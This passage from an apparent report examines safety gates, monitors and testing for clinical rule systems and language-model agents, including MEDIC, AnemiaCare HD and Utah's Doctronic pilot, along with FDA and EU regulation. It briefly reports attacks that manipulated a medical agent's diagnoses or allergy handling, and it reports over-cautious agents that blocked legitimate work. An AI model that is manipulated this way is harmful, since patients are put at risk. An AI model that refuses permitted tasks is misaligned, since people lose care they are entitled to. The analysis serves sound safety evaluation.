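In silent running, the rule checks live orders and records the results without showing them to anyone or stopping any orders. Basit, Baldwin and colleagues (2018), in *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, show how this can catch faults that tests miss. At a hospital in Dallas, they built an alert for emergency nurses. It was meant to appear when a nurse was about to give medicine by mouth to a patient with a suspected stroke, who might choke on it, and nobody had checked the patient's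 swallowing.

The team wrote 24 tests before building the alert, so every test failed at first. During the build, one test showed that the pause between repeat alerts was 2 hours instead of 24, which would have sent nurses far too many alerts. Once all the tests had passed, the team ran the alert silently and found that it often failed to fire. The code matched the written rule, but the rule covered scheduled medicines and not those ordered "as needed", which are common in an emergency department, so it left out a large group of patients.

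After the correction, the team ran the alert silently for about another 24 hours before showing it to nurses. That can be long enough to test an alert for a common event, but not for a rare one. Suppose a rule should reject about three orders a week. The chance that a working rule rejects none in one day is e^(−3/7), or 65%, so a day without rejections is almost no evidence of a fault. Over two weeks, the chance falls to e^(−6), or about 0.2%, so a lack of rejections would be strong evidence of a fault.

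Neither replay nor silent running shows whether patients do better. Doctors who followed the old metformin label would have agreed with a rule based on it, and reviewers would have found few false blocks. Only evidence about patients' outcomes could show that the label's limit was too strict.

### Is the whole system safe?

Testing the whole system means running the model, the gate and the tools together and judging the outcome by a standard other than the gate's own rules. In Sankar and colleagues' main test, the gate blocked every call that its policy forbids, but they point out that this result "holds by construction". A language model that judged the same runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of them, compared with 9.7% of runs without the gate. Some of those flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements missing from the formal policy.

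Deliberate faults can also be used to measure how well such reviewers work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into recorded runs of clinical agents and compared several ways of detecting them.

| Method | Share of inserted faults detected |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 71% |
| Majority vote of language-model judges | 87% |
| Benchmark's own grader | 91% |
| Rule-based checker and majority vote together | 97% |

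The grader has the correct answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for live patients. It also accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Among 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted, the checker flagged nine in which the agent rightly placed no order but had never looked at the blood result that justified this. If the next patient needed the order, an agent that didn't look would miss it.

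The 97% applies to the kinds of fault that the researchers thought of inserting. Detection could well be worse for faults that nobody foresaw.

### What a test without failures shows

The 3/*n* limit on the error rate after *n* independent tests without a failure comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

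(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The Duke software, for instance, had a reported violation rate of 0.0% with handoff in 2,935 cases. If that means no violations at all, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 / 2,935, or about 0.1%.

Even that limit is probably too low, because the cases came from only 645 patient encounters. A system that handles one version of a case correctly will probably handle similar versions correctly. In the extreme case where all versions of an encounter succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 645 trials and the limit is about 0.5%. Likewise, running a deterministic rule 3,000 times on the same input counts as one trial.

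The limit also covers only the failures that a test counts. The Duke test counted violations of the software's own conditions, so its limit doesn't cover other kinds of harm.

### How much risk remains

Let *v* be the rate at which the agent proposes actions that break a rule, *m* the share of these that the gate misses, and *u* the rate of harmful actions and omissions that no rule covers. The remaining risk is

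R = v × m + u

Suppose that *v* is 5%, *m* is 1% and *u* is 2%. Then

R = 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.0205, or 2.05%

In 10,000 cases, that means five violations that slip past the gate and 200 harms that no rule covers. A perfect gate would only reduce the total from 205 to 200. If new rules covered a quarter of the uncovered harms, and the gate missed 1% of those, the total would drop to about 155. Once a gate works reasonably well, finding the harms it doesn't cover is much more useful than perfecting it.

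The formula overstates the risk by counting every missed violation as harmful, and understates it by leaving out the harm from false blocks. The figures are invented. *u* is the hardest to measure because no log records it, but a hospital could estimate it by having clinicians review a random sample of what the gate allowed.

Several experiments suggest that most harm in practice is harm the rules don't cover. In the radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues, 16.7% of runs still contained a serious error with the fixed rules in place. In security tests by Sankar and colleagues, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate. The gate didn't let through a call that changed anything in any of these attacks, and the harm was in what the agent wrote. Five types of attack on a medical agent still worked 21% to 37% of the time, including attempts to manipulate a diagnosis or make the agent ignore an allergy.

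The same tests show why a low attack rate can be misleading. The gate had permission only to read data, so it also refused to register patients, and the medical agent completed 0.3% of its legitimate tasks. A safety test should always report how much useful work the system still does.

### How rules fail after release

A rule can pass every test and still stop working years later when someone changes something else. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used each alert's normal rate to estimate how many alerts were missing or extra.

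| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 | 9,774 alerts missing, from November 2009 to February 2013 |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing in 850 days |
| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade changed how parts of the code shared variables | 859,182 extra alerts within days |
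| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | After a server restart, a drug database listed no drugs of this type | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days |

The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

The amiodarone failure was very hard to notice. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert applied only after a year of treatment, so nothing seemed wrong until then. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Wright found the fault by chance when the alert did not appear for test patients during a demonstration.

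Users quickly reported the two failures that produced extra alerts. One screen recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The failures that suppressed alerts lasted for years, because clinicians rarely notice the absence of a warning they weren't expecting.

A metformin rule could fail in the same way. Suppose metformin gets a new ingredient code in the drug dictionary, but the rule still checks for the old one. The gate finds the tablet in the dictionary, finds no ingredient that matches the rule, and allows the order. Sending unknown drugs to a pharmacist wouldn't catch this order, because the tablet is in the dictionary.

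The choice between a "forbidden" rule and a "precondition" rule also affects whether a fault goes unnoticed. In the lead alert, the accidental conditions had no values to match, so the software always treated them as false. The same fault would stop a "forbidden" rule on metformin from ever rejecting an order, but it would make a "precondition" rule reject every metformin order, and doctors would complain the same day.

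Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Of these, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. Common causes included software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each mentioned by 18 respondents. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 sites, but ongoing testing had found them at only nine. Only two respondents were very confident that their checks would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so these figures can't show how common malfunctions are across hospitals.

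New products can break a rule even when nobody changes its code. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software ignored how a patient takes a drug. One alert recommended treatment for smokers unless they already took a drug to help them quit, such as varenicline. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the drug database automatically added it to the list of drugs for quitting. Smokers who used the spray then stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers discovered the error after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

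In other cases, eye drops for glaucoma suppressed an alert recommending heart drugs called beta-blockers, and cyclosporine eye drops triggered reminders for a blood test the patients didn't need. One doctor overrode that reminder with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" User comments exposed three of the four alerts that fired needlessly.

The painkiller rule has this weakness too. It applies to every NSAID, so it would hand over an order for diclofenac eye drops, which put very little of the drug into the blood. Wright and colleagues recommend considering whether to limit rules to routes that carry the drug through the body, even for drugs that currently have no other form. They also suggest software that tells staff when the drug database gains a new drug or a new route for an existing one, so that someone can check the affected rules.

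### Monitoring a rule in use

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty alerts among about 1,500 that interrupted staff in Mayo Clinic hospitals. They plotted how often clinicians overrode each alert from January to June 2023 and marked points where the rate rose or fell by a factor of two or more. They also broke the figures down by hospital, department and profession. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Override rates were stable for eight of these alerts and had risen sharply for the other three.

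A panel of more than 30 specialists then discussed why staff overrode the alerts. The panel didn't recognise one of the rising alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, so the team interviewed its builders and users. The team found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but its firing rate had risen around the time that the hospitals ended universal masking for COVID-19. A rule's firing rate can therefore change because the hospital has changed, even if the rule's code is the same.

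This method suits alerts that fire too often. It would probably miss an alert that has stopped firing, because Al Wahsh and colleagues began with the alerts that staff overrode most. It might also have missed the amiodarone fault, which gradually removed an average of 29% of the expected alerts.

A rule's failure to fire is evidence of a fault only if it should have fired several times by then. If a working rule fires λ times on average in some period, the chance that it doesn't fire at all is e^(−λ), which drops to 5% when λ is 3. A rule that normally fires 20 times a week would reach that point after about a day without firing, but one that fires once a year would take three years. Many of the most important rules guard against rare and severe errors, so counting their rejections isn't enough to show that they still work.

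A hospital can also look for the harm directly, for example with a weekly query that lists every patient who received metformin with an eGFR below 30 and no recorded override. The query should use the pharmacy's dispensing records and a separately maintained drug list, because a wrong code in the gate's own list could make both the gate and the query miss the same patients.

Hospitals can use test patients to check even the rules that rarely fire. The hospital creates fictional charts in the live system, such as one for a woman with an eGFR of 27, and submits a metformin order for her every night. If the gate doesn't reject the order, the software alerts the person responsible for the rule. The order system must keep test orders from reaching the pharmacy. A test patient whose amiodarone was entered after the code change, with a start date more than a year in the past, would have revealed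 the fault on the first night.

### Version records and retesting

When the lead alert failed, Wright's team couldn't easily find out who had changed what. Staff had to record each change by hand in a separate database, which listed no change to that rule since 2006. There was also an automatic log, but it was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see how the rule had looked.

Each time a gate makes a decision, it should therefore automatically record the versions of the rule, the drug dictionary, the kidney formula, the language model and its prompt. If investigators later trace a harmful order to a faulty version, they can list every other patient who had an order under that version.

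After any change, the hospital should test all the rules, not just the one it meant to change. The person who added the conditions to the lead alert may have been trying to edit a different rule, and testing only that rule would have missed the error. Full retesting can be fast. Basit and colleagues' complete set of tests made 6,126 checks in 165 seconds.

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
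| A rule | All rules, with replay and silent running for the changed one |
| Drug dictionary, laboratory codes or record software | All rules, using test patients in the live system |
| Clinical guidance | Whether each affected limit still matches good care |
| Language model or its prompt | The complete agent, including its repairs, handoffs, messages and notes |

Changing the model doesn't change how a rule compares 27 with 30, so the tests at the limit remain valid. Rules that use facts extracted by the model are an exception, because a new model may extract those facts differently. The new model may also break different rules, respond differently to rejections, or cause new harms that no rule covers.

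*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) shows how large these differences can be. The researchers applied the same rules to recorded runs from 23 models, including 417 unsafe runs from Claude 3.5, 14 from GPT-5 and three from o1. They conclude that the rules work regardless of the model, partly because false alarms stayed below 1% for every model. But the rules caught between 55% and 100% of violations, depending on the model. Some of that spread may be chance, since several models had few violations to catch. A hospital still shouldn't assume that a gate that caught nearly all of its old model's violations will do as well with a new model.

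The safest way to compare two models is to run the new one silently beside the old one. Both receive the same live requests, and the gate checks both sets of proposed orders, but only the old model's orders can take effect. In a clinic with 500 requests a day, six days would give 3,000 comparisons. If a type of failure never appeared, the upper limit on its rate would be about 0.1%, provided the requests were independent and someone had checked for that failure. A silent run doesn't test how the new model responds to the results of its own orders, so the first weeks of real use need closer review than usual.

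## Systems in use and their regulation

Amazon Pharmacy, the Mayo Clinic and the company Doctronic have each combined a language model with safety rules. They gave the model different jobs and put the rules in different places.

| | MEDIC (Amazon Pharmacy) | AnemiaCare HD (Mayo Clinic) | Doctronic (Utah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds the dose, frequency and other parts of a doctor's instruction | Recommends doses of anaemia drugs and iron | Questions patients and decides whether to renew a prescription |
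| What fixed code does | Assembles the instruction and withholds it if a check fails | Apparently nothing; the rules are in the prompt | Stops controlled substances; much else is undisclosed |
| What was measured | Errors that pharmacists caught | Agreement with a protocol in simulated cases | Requests, agreement with physicians and reported harm |

### MEDIC: no suggestion when a check fails

When a doctor writes "500 mg before procedure", a pharmacy technician has to turn this into directions the patient can follow, such as "take one tablet by mouth before procedure". MEDIC, a system described in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024), suggested such directions to technicians at Amazon Pharmacy. Pharmacists still checked the result.

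MEDIC's code first tidied the doctor's text using hundreds of rules. A small language model, DistilBERT, then labelled the words that gave the verb, dose, route, frequency and other details. It didn't write any text itself. Code filled gaps from a drug catalogue, put the parts in a fixed order and applied five guardrails:

1. Stop if any part contradicts the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
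2. Stop if any part has more than one value.
3. Stop if there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one.
4. Stop if there is no frequency.
5. Stop if the drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

When a guardrail fired, MEDIC made no suggestion and the technician wrote the direction unaided, as technicians had done before MEDIC. A false block was therefore a minor problem.

The guardrails mostly checked that a direction was complete and consistent, not that it was medically right. Pais and colleagues give the example of methotrexate, which can kill if a weekly dose becomes a daily one. "Daily" would pass the fourth guardrail because it is a frequency. The first guardrail would stop it only if the catalogue listed the correct frequency for methotrexate.

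On 1,200 past prescriptions, MEDIC's guardrails stopped roughly 20% of suggestions (the published figure is heavily rounded to protect Amazon's data). Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million directions, counting suggestions that would have led to a near miss, an error that staff catch before it reaches the patient. Overall, the other model made 1.51 times as many of these suggestions as MEDIC. But it made only 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions where MEDIC offered a suggestion, so MEDIC's advantage came from withholding suggestions in the hard cases. The comparison also favors MEDIC because a withheld suggestion counted as no error, even though a technician working without one can make mistakes too.

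In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the pharmacy's previous system (95% interval 26% to 40%). The share of prescriptions that received a suggestion rose by 18.3%, so the guardrails didn't make the new system less useful than the old one. The before-and-after comparison can't show how much the guardrails contributed, partly because the old system already combined rules with machine learning. The comparison also didn't count errors that the pharmacists missed.

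MEDIC could also compare a technician's finished direction with the doctor's original. It flagged 95.1% of known past errors in testing but didn't match that rate in live use.

### AnemiaCare HD: rules in the prompt

Patients on haemodialysis often have anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors treat it with iron and with drugs called ESAs, which stimulate the production of red blood cells. Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025), in *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, tested a GPT-based system, AnemiaCare HD, on a hospital protocol for both treatments. It needs six inputs in a fixed order:

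- haemoglobin
- how fast haemoglobin is changing
- whether it is rising or falling
- transferrin saturation, a measure of the iron available in the blood
- ferritin, a measure of stored iron
- the current weekly ESA dose

The researchers created 600 simulated cases, about a third of them at the protocol's limits or with conflicting results. With a loosely worded prompt, the system followed the protocol in 96 of the first 300 cases (32%). Its errors included recommending iron for patients with ferritin above 1,200 ng/mL, a level at which the protocol requires stopping iron. The researchers then wrote the rules into the prompt, set the temperature to zero and restricted the answer to a template. The system followed the protocol in all of the other 300 cases.

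Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues call their system deterministic, but its rules appear to be only in the model's instructions. They describe "deterministic prompt logic" and say that the system blocks answers outside the template, but they don't describe any separate code that does this. They acknowledge that an ordinary rule engine could apply the same rules. With no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Much of the improvement probably came from telling the model the hospital's rules, so the comparison doesn't show what a hard-coded check would add.

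Turning the published iron rules into code exposes a gap that a prompt can hide:

A hard-coded rule can set iron doses from a patient's transferrin saturation and ferritin. One such rule gives 200 mg at each of five treatments when saturation is below 20% and ferritin is below 200 ng/mL. The dose is 100 mg a week when saturation is 20 to 29% and ferritin is 200 to 800 ng/mL, and 100 mg every four weeks when saturation is 20 to 35% and ferritin is 801 to 1200 ng/mL. Iron is stopped if ferritin is 801 to 1200 ng/mL and saturation is above 35%, or if ferritin is above 1200 ng/mL at any saturation.

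    return handoff("no rule covers these values")
```

None of the published rules covers a patient with a saturation of 18% and a ferritin of 400, so the case reaches the last line. A model with the same rules in its prompt might hand the case over or produce a plausible dose. The hospital's full protocol may well cover such patients, but a developer working from the paper would have to ask the hospital.

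The protocol allows a change in ESA dose at most once every two weeks, but the date of the last change isn't among the system's six inputs. The system can recommend waiting two weeks before the next change, but it can't use those inputs to check whether two weeks have passed since the last one.

Nobody has tested AnemiaCare HD on real patients in a published trial, and Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as evidence of better decisions or outcomes. They suggest AnemiaCare HD could serve as a safety layer alongside the Anemia Control Model, an older machine-learning system that dialysis clinics in several countries already use.

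### Doctronic: renewals without an appointment

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by chatting with Doctronic's software. Utah can waive certain state rules so that companies can test AI. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

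The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it decides that a renewal is appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy; if not, a physician takes over. In the first phase, a physician reviews the prescription before the software sends it. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose.

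The public documents are much clearer about some safeguards than others.

| Safeguard | What is public | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | The full list, which the agreement makes binding | How the software enforces it |
| Controlled substances | Hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing | Little of importance |
| Length of a renewal | 30, 60 or 90 days | How many renewals each drug allows before a visit |
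| Conflicting prescription | A newer one with a different dose goes to a physician | Whether code or a model compares them |
| Drug interactions | The company checks a database | Which interactions stop a renewal |
| Complex cases | They go to a physician above "predetermined safety thresholds" | The thresholds, and whether code applies them |
| Monitoring | A language model reviews every conversation | How often it misses a problem |

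Only the hard stops for controlled substances are clearly described as fixed blocks. That description comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the programme. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported the interaction check, based on the company's own account. A drug list is easy to enforce in code, and Doctronic probably does so, but the agreement sets a duty for the company without describing the software that carries it out.

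The agreement lists 192 entries, including metformin, nine NSAIDs, and the diuretics and RAS inhibitors that make NSAIDs more dangerous for the kidneys. One of the NSAIDs is ketorolac. The US label limits ketorolac tablets to five days of use, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. The entry may refer to another form, such as eye drops, but it appears under pain and inflammation, not eye conditions. Because the list doesn't specify forms, a system that applies it correctly can still permit the wrong product.

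### The missing blood tests

The man whose eGFR has fallen to 29 after two years on metformin would be a difficult case for this system. Metformin is on the list, the label on his bottle is genuine and the pharmacy record shows regular refills, but none of these includes his creatinine. The software asks patients whether they have had the right blood tests, yet he may not know his latest result or what it means for metformin. The metformin rule described earlier would not proceed without an eGFR.

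In May 2026, Utah considered requiring access to patients' health records for prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that pharmacy records don't reliably include blood results, such as creatinine for patients taking metformin. It still recommends only encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It argues that a strict requirement would add little safety, because the programme's drug list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most and physicians check every renewal in the first phase. It adds that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without full records, and predicts that the programme will produce useful data. A requirement would also limit access for people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

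The concern about access is reasonable, because patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm. The argument from the drug list is weaker. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the metformin label calls for a kidney test at least once a year, and the memorandum proposes a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

For some drugs, the state proposed conditions that would work well as fixed rules. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the request to a physician. Current blood results would have to be on file, and the patient would see a physician at about day 90. The state also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Other conditions would need clarifying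 first. For chlorthalidone, the blood test must be on file "within 30 days of the first refill", which could mean before or after the refill.

Slides from the State of Utah later listed changes to the programme, including improved requirements on health records, a clearer process for certain drugs and the removal of one drug.

### Physician review and the medical board

In the first phase, which the agreement sets at 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before release. In the second, set at 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after release. In the third, they review 5–10% each month. Medical Economics (2026) instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The list sorts its drugs into nine groups. If these are the classes, the first phase would cover 2,250 decisions and be a much stronger test.

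The final phase could miss uncommon errors for some time. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are unsafe. If physicians review a random 5%, they have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of seeing at least one of the ten unsafe renewals. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to about 63%. They would also have to recognise the error, which is hard if they see the same incomplete record as the software. For example, two physicians can approve a metformin renewal recommended by the model because the man's eGFR of 29 is missing from the record.

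In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 physicians signed the letter, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. They objected that the state hadn't consulted them and argued that prescription renewals need a physician's authorisation for safety reasons.

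The state refused to halt the programme. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that officials said medical professionals had reviewed the programme before launch and a physician was still checking every decision. They didn't say what the reviewers had concluded overall. The physician's checks are a good defence of the first phase, but they don't support letting the software act alone later. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the programme, partly because its data might be too poor to learn from.

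### What the Utah figures show

The most detailed results come from data that Doctronic gave the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22, 2026. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians flagged 13 reviewed renewals for safety concerns because both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

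The low completion rate could mean that the software is suitably cautious, that its rules block too much or that many patients gave up. The state's slides support the first explanation, describing the system as generally overcautious. To test that explanation, someone would have to review the requests the AI didn't complete and count how many were sound.

The 13 flagged cases are also hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. They equal about 0.6% of all requests, but more than 2% of completed renewals if all 13 were completed. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the true rate of harm could be one in 200 or higher even if none of them caused harm. In November, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures for the state.

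Utah has since expanded its experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

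### When US law treats the software as a medical device

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. Aaron told KUER that software that prescribes meets the definition of a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene, although this enforcement decision doesn't amount to approval.

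Since 2016, US law has exempted some clinical decision support from device regulation. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which the agency revised in January 2026, explains the four conditions. The software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing
- work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional
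- let that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software

None of the conditions depends on whether the software uses fixed rules or a language model. A metformin alert that shows a doctor the eGFR of 27, the limit of 30 and the drug label that sets the limit fits them well. An agent that drafts orders for a doctor's approval might also qualify if the doctor can really check its reasoning. An agent that acts alone doesn't fit, because no professional reviews the recommendation first. Doctronic's later phases don't fit for the same reason, however good the fixed rules are.

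Fixed rules make the fourth condition easier to meet for the limits they set, because a doctor can read each rule and its source. Reading them doesn't show why the model chose linagliptin over another drug. A rule that blocks a doctor's own order may also fit the exemption less well than a warning, since blocking an order goes beyond making a recommendation.

If the software is a regulated device, the developer may need FDA permission before selling it and again before making a significant change. Once the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the developer can make the changes described in it without applying each time. Under the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, the developer should describe the planned changes, give the method for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

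A developer could use such a plan to update the drug dictionary, releasing each update only if it passes the full set of rule tests. A plan to replace the language model would be harder to justify, because a new model can fail in ways that the old tests don't cover. Allowing the device to place orders on its own, instead of only drafting them, would change its intended use, so it would normally need a new application.

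### EU rules and their dates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software that informs treatment decisions. Such software is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to an operation, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the software before it is sold. A prescribing agent could be in a higher class, since some prescribing errors are fatal.

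Adding a gate doesn't automatically lower the class, which depends mainly on what the software is for, but it can strengthen the application. The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risk first through safe design, then through protective measures, and last through warnings and training. A gate that stops a metformin order is a protective measure, so it ranks above an instruction in the manual to check kidney function.

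The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include any AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the Act's introduction, its definition of AI shouldn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A rule-based gate that checks doctors' orders would therefore probably fall outside the Act, though it could still be a medical device. Once the developer joins the gate to a language model, the combined product falls under both the Act and medical device law.

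These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The existing device rules still apply, so a prescribing agent can't go on sale without a device assessment.

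### Who is responsible for a rule

A fixed rule makes some mistakes much easier to trace. If a system renewed metformin for the man with an eGFR of 29 and he developed lactic acidosis, the records would differ depending on the cause of the error.

| Cause | What the log shows | Whose decision to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typed 20 instead of 30 | "eGFR 29, limit 20, allowed" | Whoever wrote and approved the rule |
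| The label changed but the rule didn't | An old rule version | Whoever had to keep it up to date |
| Nobody wrote a metformin rule | No kidney check at all | Whoever chose which drugs to cover |
| The system couldn't see his blood results | No eGFR available, allowed | Whoever let it run without them |
| A doctor released the order | A signed override and reason | The doctor, and whoever designed the override |

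A missing rule is harder to find than a wrong one because it leaves no entry in the log, but it may be no easier to excuse. The metformin limit is printed on the label, so a developer who lists metformin as a permitted drug could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Having a written rule isn't a complete defence either. A hospital that still applied the creatinine limit from before 2016 could show that its software had worked as designed, but it couldn't justify using an outdated limit.

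In Utah, responsibility for the missing eGFR is especially unclear. Doctronic designed the software, the state chose not to require health records, a physician may have reviewed only earlier cases, and a pharmacist dispensed the drug. Under the agreement, patients can still seek legal remedies from Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the state office and the licensing division. The division also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal.

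Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The state's slides list updated terms among the later changes. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, said courts hadn't yet settled who is liable for such errors, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

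An injured patient also needs evidence of what the software did. Doctronic promised to log every decision, but the agreement exempts its AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The patient might therefore have to go to court to learn whether the software checked anything about their kidneys.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent, including a defect caused by a missing safety update that was within its control. An outdated metformin limit could be such a defect. A hospital that substantially changes a supplier's product can take on the manufacturer's liability, so before editing a supplied limit it should find out whether the edit counts as a substantial change.

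A contract between the supplier and the hospital can settle many of these responsibilities before anyone is hurt. For each rule, it should specify who chooses the limit, who updates it, who provides the data and who responds to handoffs. It should do the same for the list of permitted drugs, because adding a drug without a rule is also a safety decision.
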